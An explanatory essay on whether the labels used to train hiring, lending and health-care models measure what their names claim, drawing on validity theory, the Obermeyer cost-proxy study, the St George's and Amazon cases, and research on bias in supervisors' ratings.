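Suppose a nurse sees fewer patients than her colleagues because she takes time to reassure each one. If the hospital labels nurses by patients seen per shift, she will be labeled a bad nurse. The general factor suggests that nurses who are good with patients tend to be good at the rest of the job too, but that is a claim about nurses on average, and this nurse is good at reassuring patients but slower at seeing them.

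The purpose-relative reply does better. If the hospital's only aim is to get patients home sooner, it can study whether reassured patients recover faster. The results might show that she is one of its best nurses and that the label mismeasured her performance. But if the hospital also values comfort for its own sake, it has to decide how many extra patients an hour of reassurance is worth, which it can't learn from recovery times.

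Suppose a borrower owes 100 a month and always pays in full, but 40 days late. Each late payment costs the lender 2 in reminders and about 1.10 in interest on the overdue money. A lender that charges a late fee of 5 gains 1.90 a month from the delay, while a lender that charges no fee loses 3.10. If the aim is profit, it is a fact that the lateness is good for the first lender and bad for the second.

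It would be odd, however, to call the borrower more trustworthy at the first lender, since they keep and break the same promises at both and only the fees differ. So a lender can use "profitable to us" as its target instead of "trustworthy", but the two don't mean the same thing. Whether the borrower is trustworthy depends on whether punctuality matters more than paying in the end, and perhaps on why the money is late. Someone whose wages arrive after the due date is quite different from someone who forgets. Two people could agree on every payment in the file and still disagree about whether the borrower is trustworthy.

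### Conflicting aims and outsiders

Campbell and Wiernik acknowledge that an organisation may have several goals and that these can conflict. In that case there may be no best employee, even when everyone agrees on the goals and on the facts. Suppose a hospital wants speed, accuracy and reassurance, and ranks three nurses on each:

| Aim | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
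| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Reassurance | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three aims, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so none of them beats both of the others. The hospital can still rank them by giving the aims different weights, but it then has to justify the weights.

Campbell and Wiernik hold that the people empowered by the organisation's charter must approve its choice of goals. This settles who may decide within the hospital, but it doesn't give patients a reason to accept the decision. A patient can agree that the slow nurse is a poor nurse by the hospital's standard and still think the standard is wrong. Rejected applicants and borrowers are in a similar position, since they were turned down under a definition they had no part in choosing.

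Alexandrova proposes three rules for mixed claims that could also apply to labels. Researchers should first state the values behind a measure, then check whether the result holds under the other definitions that people defend. If it doesn't, they should consult the people concerned, including those whom the measure will affect. A label for the five call-centre workers would fail the second check, because nobody was in the top two by calls, by rating and by length of stay, so consultation would be needed. The UK's Office for National Statistics held a similar consultation between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include. The resulting measure combined subjective items, such as life satisfaction, with objective ones, such as life expectancy.

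A private employer is freer than a statistics office to set its own aims, and it may not want applicants to help define a good employee. Alexandrova admits that such consultations are expensive and that nobody knows how well they would work. Consultation also can't prove that a definition is correct, but it can give the people who lose out under that definition some reason to regard it as legitimate, which a high accuracy score can't do.

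## How can one test whether a label measures what its name says?

An organisation that has defined a good employee still has to check whether its label fits the definition. No instrument measures merit directly, so the organisation can't check the label the way it could check recorded heights with a tape measure. Psychologists had the same difficulty with traits such as anxiety and intelligence, and the methods they developed to check whether their tests measured those traits also work on labels.

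### Validity without a tape measure

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what research should support a psychological test before it is published. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of its members, explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, and became the standard reference. Testers had usually checked a test by correlating it with a criterion, meaning an outcome they cared about. For example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something the employer does care about. This method works as long as everyone accepts the criterion. Otherwise, the tester has to check the criterion against a better one, then check that one too, and so on without end.

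Construct validation avoids the regress by drawing on many imperfect comparisons. In an example from the paper, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation, although no single comparison proved it.

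Cronbach and Meehl also warned against assuming that an expert's judgement is better than the test. They imagined a psychiatrist who rates a patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. In the test being checked, the sign of rigidity is counting the dots in a drawing, which may be just as good a sign as straightening a blotter. Employers face the same problem when they check a hiring test against supervisors' ratings, because the ratings are also judgements and may be less accurate than the test.

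In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give a score, not of the test itself. A rating of 4 may be a valid record of the supervisor's opinion of someone but an invalid measure of merit. Messick named two main ways a measure can go wrong, and most measures have both problems to some degree. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as when a rating ignores the help a worker gives to colleagues, or it can include something irrelevant, such as the supervisor's fondness for people who share a hobby.

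### Checking a supervisor's rating

Jacobs and Wallach combined these ideas with others from education and political science into a list of checks for computational systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the list to language models used as judges. Suppose a company labels each employee with their supervisor's rating out of 5 and calls that rating "performance".

The first thing to check is reliability, since a rating that changes at random can't measure much. One way is to have the supervisor rate the same people again a month later. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Teachers seldom change that much in a year. Jacobs and Wallach leave out agreement between raters as less relevant to quantitative methods, but it matters a great deal when the label is an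 opinion. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.5 and their errors are random and unrelated, one rating can correlate at most √0.5, or about 0.71, with the quality both are trying to judge. If the supervisors share a prejudice, however, their ratings will agree more without being more accurate.

Content validity is the degree to which the rating covers all of job performance and nothing else. To assess it, the company can compare the rating form with a description of the job and check how much of the work the supervisor sees, since a supervisor who works days has little basis for rating the night shift.

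To test convergent validity, the company compares the rating with other measures of performance. In the call-centre example, the rating has a rank correlation of 0.1 with calls resolved and −0.3 with months in the job. These results are poor, but they don't show that the rating is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when two measures of one construct disagree, either measure could be wrong, or the construct itself could be badly conceived. Good agreement can also mislead, because two supervisors who rely on the same office gossip will give similar ratings.

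A rating has discriminant validity if it correlates with things other than performance no more strongly than their real connection to performance would produce. Some correlation with age is no surprise, since more experienced workers may perform better. Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with children's age. Older children do know more, but an item that follows age so closely is probably measuring little else.

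The company tests predictive validity by checking whether the rating predicts something relevant that didn't go into it, such as customer complaints the following year. This is easy to confuse with the usual test of a model, which checks how well the model predicts the ratings. A model can do that very accurately even if the ratings predict nothing. Work psychologists also use "predictive validity" for the correlation between a hiring test and later performance, which is usually measured by ratings.

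Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. When US school districts began to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores, some teachers narrowed their lessons to what the test covered. Staff whose careers depend on a supervisor's rating may likewise spend more time on whatever the supervisor notices. Messick included such effects in construct validity, but separated harm caused by mismeasurement from harm caused by an accurate measure. If night-shift workers miss promotions because supervisors never see their work, the rating needs fixing. But the rating may be accurate if they miss out because the company trains only its day staff, and the company then has to decide what to do about the training.

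Jacobs and Wallach also list face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether they fit what researchers already believe about the construct). They regard validity as a matter of degree, so a company can't declare its rating valid just by checking off each item on the list.

### An accurate model with a bad label

A developer could skip all of these checks and still report high accuracy. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, someone decides how the recorded label relates to the thing they want to know. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that label. Accuracy on held-out labels tests only the prediction step. Many developers take the measurement step without noticing, by using the label as it stands.

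Consider two groups of 100 people, each with 50 who are able to do a job well. A rater labels everyone in the first group correctly. In the second group, the rater labels 20 of the able people "bad". If q is 1 for an able person and 0 for anyone else, the label is

y = q + e

where e is the rater's error. It is always 0 in the first group. In the second group it is −1 for 20 people and 0 for the other 80, so it averages −0.2.

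Suppose a model learns to reproduce these labels perfectly, perhaps because the features include whatever the rater disliked. It picks 50 people from the first group and 30 from the second. The true positive rate in the table is the share of good people that the model picks.

| | Checked against the label | Checked against ability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 200 people | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate, first group | 100% | 100% |
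| True positive rate, second group | 100% | 60% |

A common fairness test compares true positive rates between groups, and the model passes it if the developer calculates those rates from the labels. The labels mark the 20 able people it rejects as bad workers, so their rejections count as correct.

The ordinary test would even lead the developer to choose the wrong model. A second model that picked all 100 able people would disagree with the rater about 20 of them, so its accuracy on the labels would be only 90 per cent, lower than the first model's.

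A careful developer would notice that the first model picks 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. But the labels would be the same if the second group had only 30 able people and the rater had made no mistakes. To tell whether the rater made mistakes, the developer needs information about ability that doesn't come from the rater.

### When the decision affects the label

Unlike in the example, real employers and lenders have labels only for the people they accepted, and accepting them may have changed how they turned out. Guerdan and colleagues use causal diagrams to distinguish these problems, and identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. One is measurement error, like the rater's. The other four arise only when a decision affects the outcome, as it does in hiring and lending.

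The best known of these is selective labels. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications, grants 600 loans and sees 60 borrowers default, a rate of 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 applicants would have defaulted. If the bank had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anything from 6 per cent (if none of the 400 had defaulted) to 46 per cent (if all of them had). The bank can't narrow that range using records of the 600 unless it assumes something about the 400.

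Two of the other biases can invalidate the bank's natural assumption that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same features. Selection bias occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so that some kinds of people are scarce in the data. If a bank rarely lent to people under 25, its model will have few such cases to learn from and will probably be worse at judging them. Confounding occurs when something outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 applicants had no credit history, and a loan officer approved only the ten who brought a reassuring letter from an employer. One of the ten defaulted. If the letters aren't in the data, the model will also estimate a 10 per cent risk for the 90 applicants who had no letter.

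The decision can also change the outcome directly, which Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. A bank might phone its riskiest borrowers before each payment is due. If the calls work, those borrowers will default no more often than others. A model trained on the records will then rate people like them as safe, which is true only while the bank keeps phoning. Similarly, an employer who gives some new staff a mentor will find it hard to tell how much the mentor contributed to their good ratings.

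An accurate prediction can also fail to do any good, because any benefit depends on the effects of the decisions based on it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that an organisation that adopts a predictive model is changing its policy and should measure how the change affects people. One of their examples is Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school. An observational study suggested that the system had little or no effect on how pupils did.

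Guerdan and colleagues recommend several checks on the measurement step. An organisation with more than one plausible label can train a model on one and see how well it predicts the others. It can also calculate how much error in the label would overturn a conclusion. In the two-group example, the conclusion that the groups differ in ability fails if the rater marked down 20 able people in the second group, so the developer should ask whether that many mistakes are plausible.

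The simplest check is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed in a 2018 study of child welfare screening. You imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what would still worry you about using it. The model in the two-group example already predicts its label perfectly, and it still rejects 20 able people.

Researchers often ignore these problems too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a model. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the label as if it were the real target and assumed that the decisions had no effect on the outcomes.

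### Trying to prove that a model predicts the wrong thing

A developer who can't measure ability directly can at least check whether the model is predicting something it shouldn't, such as gender. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this check, known as discriminant validity, into a statistical test. The test starts with a list of one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable one. Using cases set aside for this step, the analyst converts the model's score into a probability for each outcome. Then, for each person in a fresh set of cases, the analyst calculates the loss, which is how far each probability was from the truth. The model passes if the loss is higher for the unacceptable outcome by more than chance would explain.

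The null hypothesis is that the model predicts the unacceptable outcome at least as well as the acceptable ones. Passing the test requires strong evidence against this hypothesis, but a failure is inconclusive because the analyst may have had too few cases.

Coston tried the test on data about US law students. The model used their law school admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7 per cent of people and better than all three for only 2.4 per cent. It did not pass for race, because it predicted whether a person was white better than all three acceptable outcomes for 91 per cent of people.

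That last figure is less alarming than it looks, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. After the conversion, a score that contains no information would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white, with a loss of −ln(0.93), or about 0.07, for each white person. It would give everyone a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades, with a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. So for 93 per cent of people, even a useless score would seem to predict race better than it predicts first-year grades. Coston includes the conversion partly to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't remove this effect. The same effect may also explain why a second model, which Coston had trained to conceal race, failed too, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race and 0.16 with first-year grades.

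Coston reports another result that doesn't depend on group size. The original model scores a randomly chosen white person above a randomly chosen non-white person 89 per cent of the time. It scores a randomly chosen person with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63 per cent of the time, although it was trained to tell these two groups apart. The worry about race is therefore justified, but this comparison is better evidence for it than the test is.

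In a second trial, Coston examined COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The acceptable outcome was arrest within two years, and the unacceptable ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass the test for either unacceptable outcome. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold, which illustrates why Coston calls such results inconclusive.

A model can also pass the test while predicting a poor stand-in. The faulty model in the two-group example would pass easily if the rater's labels were the acceptable outcome and group membership the unacceptable one. It predicts the labels perfectly, but someone who guessed people's groups from its output would be right only 60 per cent of the time. Coston accepts this limitation and recommends the test only alongside checks of other kinds of validity.

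### Health costs and health needs

The most convincing demonstration of a bad label comes from medicine, where researchers could separately measure what the label was supposed to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The program actually predicted how much each patient would cost. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

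The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The program did not use race as an input. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The program was close to fair when judged by its label, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

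Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap to the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients, probably because they had poorer access to care and the health system treated them worse. In the notation of the two-group example, cost is y, need is q, and the error e depends on race. A model that predicts such a label more accurately also reproduces the error more closely.

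To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a program without the gap. They replaced White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. Each model predicted the other two models' labels reasonably well. Yet Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Comparing the models on accuracy alone might have missed this effect of the label.

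Doctors, who could see patients' records and made the final decision on enrolment, corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those they enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that selected at random among patients with similar scores. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, and a label that combined cost with health removed most of it.

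The count of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need. An illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits. But missed diagnoses would make them look healthier than they were, so the real gap may be larger than the measured one. The study leaves open whether the sickest patients benefit most from extra care, which the health systems assumed when they set up the programs.

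### When people disagree about the construct

Health also has several components, and doctors could disagree about how to weigh diabetes against kidney disease. That hardly mattered here, because Black patients were sicker at a given score on nearly every measure the researchers tried. In the call centre, the measures conflict, and it isn't clear which should count as performance.

Suppose the company finds a correlation of 0.4 between supervisors' ratings and workers' friendliness. A manager who thinks friendliness is part of the job will take this as evidence that the rating covers what it should. Another manager, who accepts the same data and method but thinks the job is to solve customers' problems, will say that friendliness has contaminated the rating. Messick describes a similar case in schools, where skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical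 knowledge but is part of what the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics calls "mathematical power".

Some researchers therefore say that nobody can establish content validity until people agree on what the construct means. Jacobs and Wallach think this requirement is impractical, since people want to measure many things they disagree about. They ask only that whoever builds the measure state which meaning they have adopted. The company could then show that its rating is a valid measure of performance as the company defines it. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about the definition openly, because those affected can't easily join in when the argument appears to be about mathematics.

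Coston's test depends on the same kind of decision. Before running it on the ratings, the company would have to decide whether friendliness is one of the acceptable outcomes or the unacceptable one, and the two managers would disagree.

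## What do the labels used in hiring record?

Employers and vendors keep most hiring models private, along with the staff records used to train them, so outsiders rarely see the labels. A few have become public through an official inquiry or a leak. Psychologists have also spent decades studying the performance ratings that many employers use as labels.

### Past decisions at a medical school

In the 1970s, assessors at St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three-quarters of their 2,500 applicants a year on the written application alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wanted to automate this work to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how the assessors screened applications and wrote a program to mimic them. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal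 editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, it had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

Franglen wrote the program's rules by hand rather than using machine learning, but the panel's gradings still served as labels because the program had to match them. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

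In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who had been asking the dean how the school chose its students, walked past an office where an administrator was running the program. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes asking the administrator to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian. The program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview, since low scores were better. When Collier asked for the same applicant to be entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The official inquiry later found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being female added 3 on average, which together equal the 18-point difference Collier saw.

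Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview only because of their sex or racial origin. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the finding and had revised its procedures. The school offered places to three people it had rejected.

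Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected bias already in the system. The school had trusted the program because its decisions closely matched the panel's, but a program that matches a prejudiced panel has to reproduce its prejudice. Sixty people are only 3 per cent of 2,000, so a program could match even a fair panel's decisions on almost everyone and still do this much harm.

The school had several chances to notice. When staff reviewed the program and questioned its rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen told them the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make little difference. The administrator had raised concerns in 1984, and a manager had replied that the matter should stay confidential. The commission criticised the many staff who did not know what the program contained, and those who knew but did not report it.

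The program made the discrimination easier to prove. Collier could change two entries and see the score change, which nobody could have done with a panel. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

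### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is a more famous example, but its label is much less clear. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built programs to review CVs and rate candidates from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

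By 2015 Amazon knew that its hiring models rated men and women differently for technical jobs. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing code, and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The company told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

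The word "women's" would lower a CV's score only if CVs containing it tended to have worse labels. A common explanation for the penalty, that most of the CVs came from men, leaves out this step. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply, and Amazon hires 100 of the men and 10 of the women (the figures are invented). Ten times as many men get jobs, but men and women each have a 10 per cent chance, so marking women down would not help a model predict who gets hired.

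Amazon's recruiters may have turned down women more often than equally good men, which would have biased the labels in the same way as the gradings at St George's. But Dastin reports only that the models looked for patterns in past CVs, so the labels may not have been decisions at all. If the team scored people by how closely they resembled past applicants, unusual words would have counted against a candidate even if Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate.

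Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose omitted variable bias as another explanation. The labels could have been fair and the features incomplete. Suppose Amazon hired every applicant who had run large computer systems and nobody else, and that 60 of 100 male applicants had this experience but only 40 of 100 female applicants did. If the terms on the CVs don't reveal the experience, the best estimate of an applicant's chance of being hired is 60 per cent for a man and 40 per cent for a woman. A model will then use words like "women's" to tell men from women, and will mark down a woman who has the experience, although no recruiter did.

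Dastin's account fits this explanation fairly well, since a list of terms can show that a CV mentions a programming language but not how well the applicant writes it. But the account fits biased labels equally well, and Isley and colleagues note that the two problems often look the same in practice. They need different remedies. Amazon needed better information about applicants if the features were incomplete, but if the recruiters were prejudiced, that information might only have helped the models copy them more exactly.

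Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said it was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut it down. It is therefore hard to tell from this case how a working model would have treated women.

### How much of a rating comes from the worker?

A supervisor's rating depends partly on the worker and partly on the supervisor. Suppose a strict supervisor rates two workers 2 and 3, and a lenient one rates the same workers 4 and 5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean of 3.5, is 1.25. The difference between the supervisors accounts for 1.00 of this and the difference between the workers for 0.25, so 80 per cent of the variance comes from the supervisors.

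These supervisors agree about which worker is better, but in most companies each worker has only one supervisor. If the strict supervisor rates the better worker and the lenient one rates the other, the company's records will show a 3 for the better worker and a 4 for the worse one.

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated how much of the variance in managers' ratings came from their performance and how much came from the raters. They studied two groups, of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves. Agreement between different raters is evidence about the manager. If only one rater gives a manager high marks on everything, those marks probably reflect the rater more than the manager. The raters' personal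 tendencies accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in one group and 53 per cent in the other, while the managers' own performance accounted for only 21 and 25 per cent. Most of the rest was random error.

Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues (2020), in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, doubt these figures, partly because Scullen and colleagues' statistical method has produced misleading results elsewhere. In their own two samples, of 392 and 342 people, they separated the effect of the individual rater from that of the rater's role. Individual raters accounted for 17 and 6 per cent of the variance in people's scores on each aspect of performance. The rater's role accounted for between 31 and 58 per cent, depending on the sample and on how they averaged the scores. They suggest that people in different roles see different behaviour. For example, a manager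 may notice that someone works hard, while a peer notices that the same person never joins in socially.

Psychologists also disagree about what the split implies for hiring tests. Foster and colleagues argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that a test can't predict how strict an applicant's future supervisor will be, since the two have not yet met. They therefore think it fair to judge a test only against the worker's part of the variance in ratings, which they put at roughly 25 per cent. They combined published results for four common tools: mental ability tests, structured interviews, and measures of emotional intelligence and personality. Together these explained 16.4 per cent of the variance in ratings, which is about 66 per cent of what they could have explained (0.164 / 0.25).

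Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, reply that the 25 per cent counts only what bosses, peers and subordinates all agree on. Something that two bosses agree on but peers don't see is also information about the worker, and a test might predict it. They reanalysed the figures from Jackson and colleagues, leaving out differences that could not affect how workers compare with each other. They put the consistent part of the variance at 52.5 or 67.7 per cent, depending on whether differences between the questions on the rating form count as error. A test that correlates at 0.20 with ratings explains 4 per cent of the total variance in those ratings. That is 16 per cent of the predictable variance if 25 per cent of the total is predictable, as Foster and colleagues believe, but 5.9 per cent if 67.7 per cent is.

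The higher figure is close to the result of a larger analysis by Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), whose co-authors also include Sackett. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* combined 132 samples and found an average correlation of 0.65 between different supervisors' ratings of the same employees. The correlation was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs.

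Sackett and colleagues have the stronger case if the label is a supervisor's rating, because a model trained on such ratings can learn whatever supervisors tend to agree on. But that model learns only the supervisors' view. If Jackson and colleagues are right about roles, a model trained on peers' ratings of the same staff could rank different applicants highest.

Training on more ratings can reduce the effect of supervisors' random strictness or leniency, but not the effect of prejudice they share. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that shared prejudice would count towards the variance attributed to the worker, because the supervisors would agree with each other.

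Foster and colleagues don't want to treat all of the rater's influence on a rating as error, because one supervisor may value a style of work that another dislikes. They suggest that companies could measure what each supervisor values and match people accordingly, which might make teams happier. But if a company used such ratings to train a hiring model, "good employee" would mean an employee a particular boss is likely to approve of.

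### Race and supervisors' ratings

Researchers have looked for shared prejudice by comparing the ratings that Black and white raters give. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies with white raters and 14 with Black raters. The correlation between workers' race and their ratings was 0.183 for white raters and −0.220 for Black raters, so each group tended to give higher ratings to workers of its own race. The effect was more common in real workplaces where few staff were Black.

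A correlation of 0.183 means that race accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance in ratings, but a correlation of this size can matter a great deal when a company picks out its best staff. If there are equal numbers of Black and white workers, and ratings in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average ratings differ by about 0.37 standard deviations. About 13 per cent of the white workers would then be in the top tenth of all staff, compared with 7 per cent of the Black workers. A model built on the traits of the top tenth would therefore be based on almost twice as many white workers as Black workers.

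The correlation could reflect prejudice among white raters or real differences in performance, perhaps because the company had trained some staff better than others. To separate these explanations, Pulakos, White and colleagues (*Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings*, 1989) looked at workers who had each been rated by one Black and one white person. Both raters were judging the same worker, so differences in performance could not explain a disagreement between them. The researchers found that race had minimal effects on the ratings.

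McKay and McDaniel (2006) describe a 1991 study in which supervisors rated Black workers lower than white workers. Most of the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for scores on a cognitive ability test. This supports the fairness of the ratings only if the test was equally fair to both groups. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, describe a growing consensus that employment tests often disadvantage minority candidates who do the job about as well as white candidates. If that was true of this test, fair supervisors should have rated Black workers higher than white workers with the same test score, and equal ratings at the same score would be a sign of bias.

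Stauffer and Buckley (2005), in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, re-examined the data that had led many personnel psychologists to believe supervisors' ratings were free of racial bias. They concluded that this belief was mistaken and that the same research gave reason to suspect bias.

An invented example shows how one set of data can support both views. Black and white supervisors rate the same workers, with these average results:

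| | White workers | Black workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White supervisors | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Black supervisors | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

The racial gap in ratings is 0.3 points larger when the supervisor is white, even though the workers are the same people. At least one group of supervisors must be letting race influence its ratings, unless the two groups see different parts of the work. We can't tell from the table which group's ratings are more accurate, but if nearly all of a company's supervisors are white, its labels will contain something close to the larger gap. If individual ratings vary widely, race will still explain very little of the variance, and a researcher could reasonably call its effect minimal.

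Finding out who is right requires a measure of performance that does not come from the raters. Mracek's student thesis, *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source* (2011), compared ratings with the results of walk-through tests of how well people did their jobs. Both supervisors and peers rated minority workers higher than the tests justified, and supervisors from the majority group did not mark them down.

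One thesis can't settle the matter, and its result depends on whether the tests were fair. An error in favour of minority workers would also be label bias, but with the opposite effect on a model. The studies' results conflict, so an employer can't assume that its ratings are fair, or that it knows which way they are biased.

### Sales and length of stay

Sales figures can reflect a manager's opinion even though nobody has to give one, because managers often influence who gets the chance to sell. Suppose a manager gives one seller 100 enquiries from existing customers, of whom 30 per cent buy, and gives an equally good seller 100 cold contacts, of whom 10 per cent buy. The records will show 30 sales for the first seller and 10 for the second. If the manager gave the better enquiries to a favourite, the sales figures partly record the manager's opinion. They will also match the manager's ratings,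 so a company that checks one against the other may wrongly conclude that both are accurate.

Length of stay has a different problem, because people leave jobs for many reasons. One employee may leave after eight months because a rival offered more money, another because the company closed the branch, and a third because their supervisor bullied them. All three get the label "8", which records the effects of what the rival, the company or the supervisor did, as well as something about the worker. If a company loses staff because of one bad supervisor, a model trained on these labels could learn to give lower scores to applicants who resemble the people who worked for that supervisor.

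Length of stay is also an incomplete label for anyone who still works at the company. If two people joined ten years ago and only one has left, after a year, only that person has a final length of stay. If the company trains its model only on former employees, it leaves out the people who stayed longest. It can avoid this by predicting whether people stay past a cutoff, such as one year, but then it has to choose the cutoff and wait that long for each new label.

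The vendor Evolv worked with labels of this kind. It stopped using distance from work as an input because distance could reveal race. Whether dropping such an input helps applicants depends on the model's other inputs.

Suppose 70 of 100 past workers who lived nearby stayed for a year, compared with 40 of 100 who lived far away. Half of the workers went to school A and half to school B, and the school made no difference to how long they stayed. But 80 per cent of those from school A lived far away, compared with 20 per cent of those from school B. A model that knows the distance gives everyone who lives nearby a 70 per cent chance of staying. If the company removes distance but keeps the school, the estimates become:

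school A: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%

school B: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% = 64%

An applicant from school A who lives next door to the office now gets 46 per cent instead of 70. If most people from school A are Black, the change meant to protect Black applicants has hurt this one, although those who live far away have gained 6 points. Removing the school as well would give everyone 55 per cent, as long as no other input revealed where they lived.

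Instead of changing the inputs, the employer could ask why people left, or help with travel costs and see whether they stay longer.

### What vendors disclose

Many employers buy their hiring tools, so the vendor and the client share the choice of label. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues studied what vendors' websites disclosed about how the tools were built and checked. They started with more than 300 recruitment companies and narrowed these down to the ones that offered algorithmic assessments of applicants. The final version of their paper covers 18 vendors.

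Eight of the vendors built assessments from data about the client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome to predict, such as performance reviews, sales or length of stay. Even a vendor skilled at building models may therefore know little about how the client's managers rate people.

Seven other vendors tailored their tools without using such data. In some cases, an expert or the client picked the traits that seemed most relevant to the job, and the vendor combined applicants' scores on those traits into a "fit" score. This avoids copying the company's past ratings, but someone still has to decide what counts as "grit" and how much of it the job needs. Raghavan and colleagues point out that traits like grit are constructs, so a vendor has to check its measure of one against another test.

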